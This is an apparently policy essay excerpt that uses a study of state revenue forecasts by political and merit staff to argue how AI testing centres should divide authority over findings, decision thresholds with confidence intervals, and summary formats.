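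In *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*, Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006) studied revenue forecasts by the executive branches of all 50 American states from 1987 to 2002. They measured error as the gap between forecast and actual revenue, as a percentage of actual revenue. The average error was about 7%, which is the error a state would have if it predicted $10.7 billion and collected $10 billion.

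They expected political and career officials to make opposite mistakes. Governors of either party like optimistic revenue forecasts, because these leave room for tax cuts or new spending. Professional forecasters tend to be cautious, since they get into more trouble for predicting too much revenue than too little. If an office's head and its staff are chosen through different systems, each might correct the other's bias.

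The table gives the average errors implied by the study's main model. Krause and colleagues report the figures for merit staff, and the figures for staff whom the director can hire outside the civil service come from the same calculation.

| Who chooses the budget director | Error with merit staff | Error with staff hired outside the merit system |
|---|---|---|
| Governor alone | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| Governor or an appointee, with another party's approval | 5.3% | 9.5% |
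| Head of a department | 7.7% | 6.5% |

The most accurate combination was merit staff under a politically chosen director whose appointment needed someone else's approval. Under a director chosen by the governor alone, merit staff clearly did better than other staff. Where staff were outside the merit system, directors chosen by a department head clearly did better than those chosen by the governor. The results of the other two comparisons could be due to chance, including the one suggesting that merit staff do better under a political director than under one chosen by a department head. Estimates for directors chosen by a department head are also less certain because only about 6% of the observations had one.

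The finding about staff is more dependable. Errors were about four percentage points lower with merit staffing, while the way a state chose its director made no clear difference on its own. This suggests that, for an AI testing centre, protecting the people who run the tests may matter more than who appoints the director.

The study gives only limited support for strictly separating the finding from the decision. Its political directors and career staff worked on the same forecast, and Krause and colleagues think they improved it by challenging each other's assumptions. A rule that kept appointees away from the finding would prevent this exchange. A testing centre could get some of the benefit by letting an appointee question a draft in writing and having the staff answer and keep the final say. There is also less to deter bad corrections in AI testing, because an appointee who plays down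 a model's abilities may never be proved wrong, whereas a governor who inflates a forecast faces a budget shortfall within a year or two.

### Thresholds and summaries

The main difficulty with the mixed position is that some parts of a finding involve policy choices. Suppose officials will restrict any model able to complete a simulated network attack more than half the time. Larch, the hypothetical developer, submits a model that succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts, apparently passing. With so few attempts, though, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

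Someone has to decide how to act on that uncertainty. If officials restrict a model only when they are confident that its true success rate is above half, they would need to see at least 9 successes in 10 attempts. If they restrict it unless they are confident that the rate is below half, 2 successes would be enough. For any result from 2 to 8, whether the model is restricted depends on which rule they use, even though the test and the threshold are the same.

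Technical staff can calculate the range, but they can't use technical expertise to settle whether the developer or the public should bear the risk of a mistake. Appointees have a better claim to choose both that rule and the threshold. They should publish both before the test, because an official who already knows the score can pick whichever rule gives the preferred answer. Staff could also run more attempts. If the model succeeded in 40 of 100, the plausible range would narrow to between 30% and 50%, and the choice of rule would matter much less.

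Rules for summaries are harder to set in advance. Staff who write every summary have some influence over decisions that nobody elected them to make, while appointees who edit summaries can soften a result. A fixed format would limit both risks. The first paragraph could be required to state the model's version, the number of attempts, the success rate with its range, and the scores of comparable models. The staff would sign that text, and an appointee who disagreed could attach a signed comment, as the defense secretary can with a report from the Pentagon's test director.
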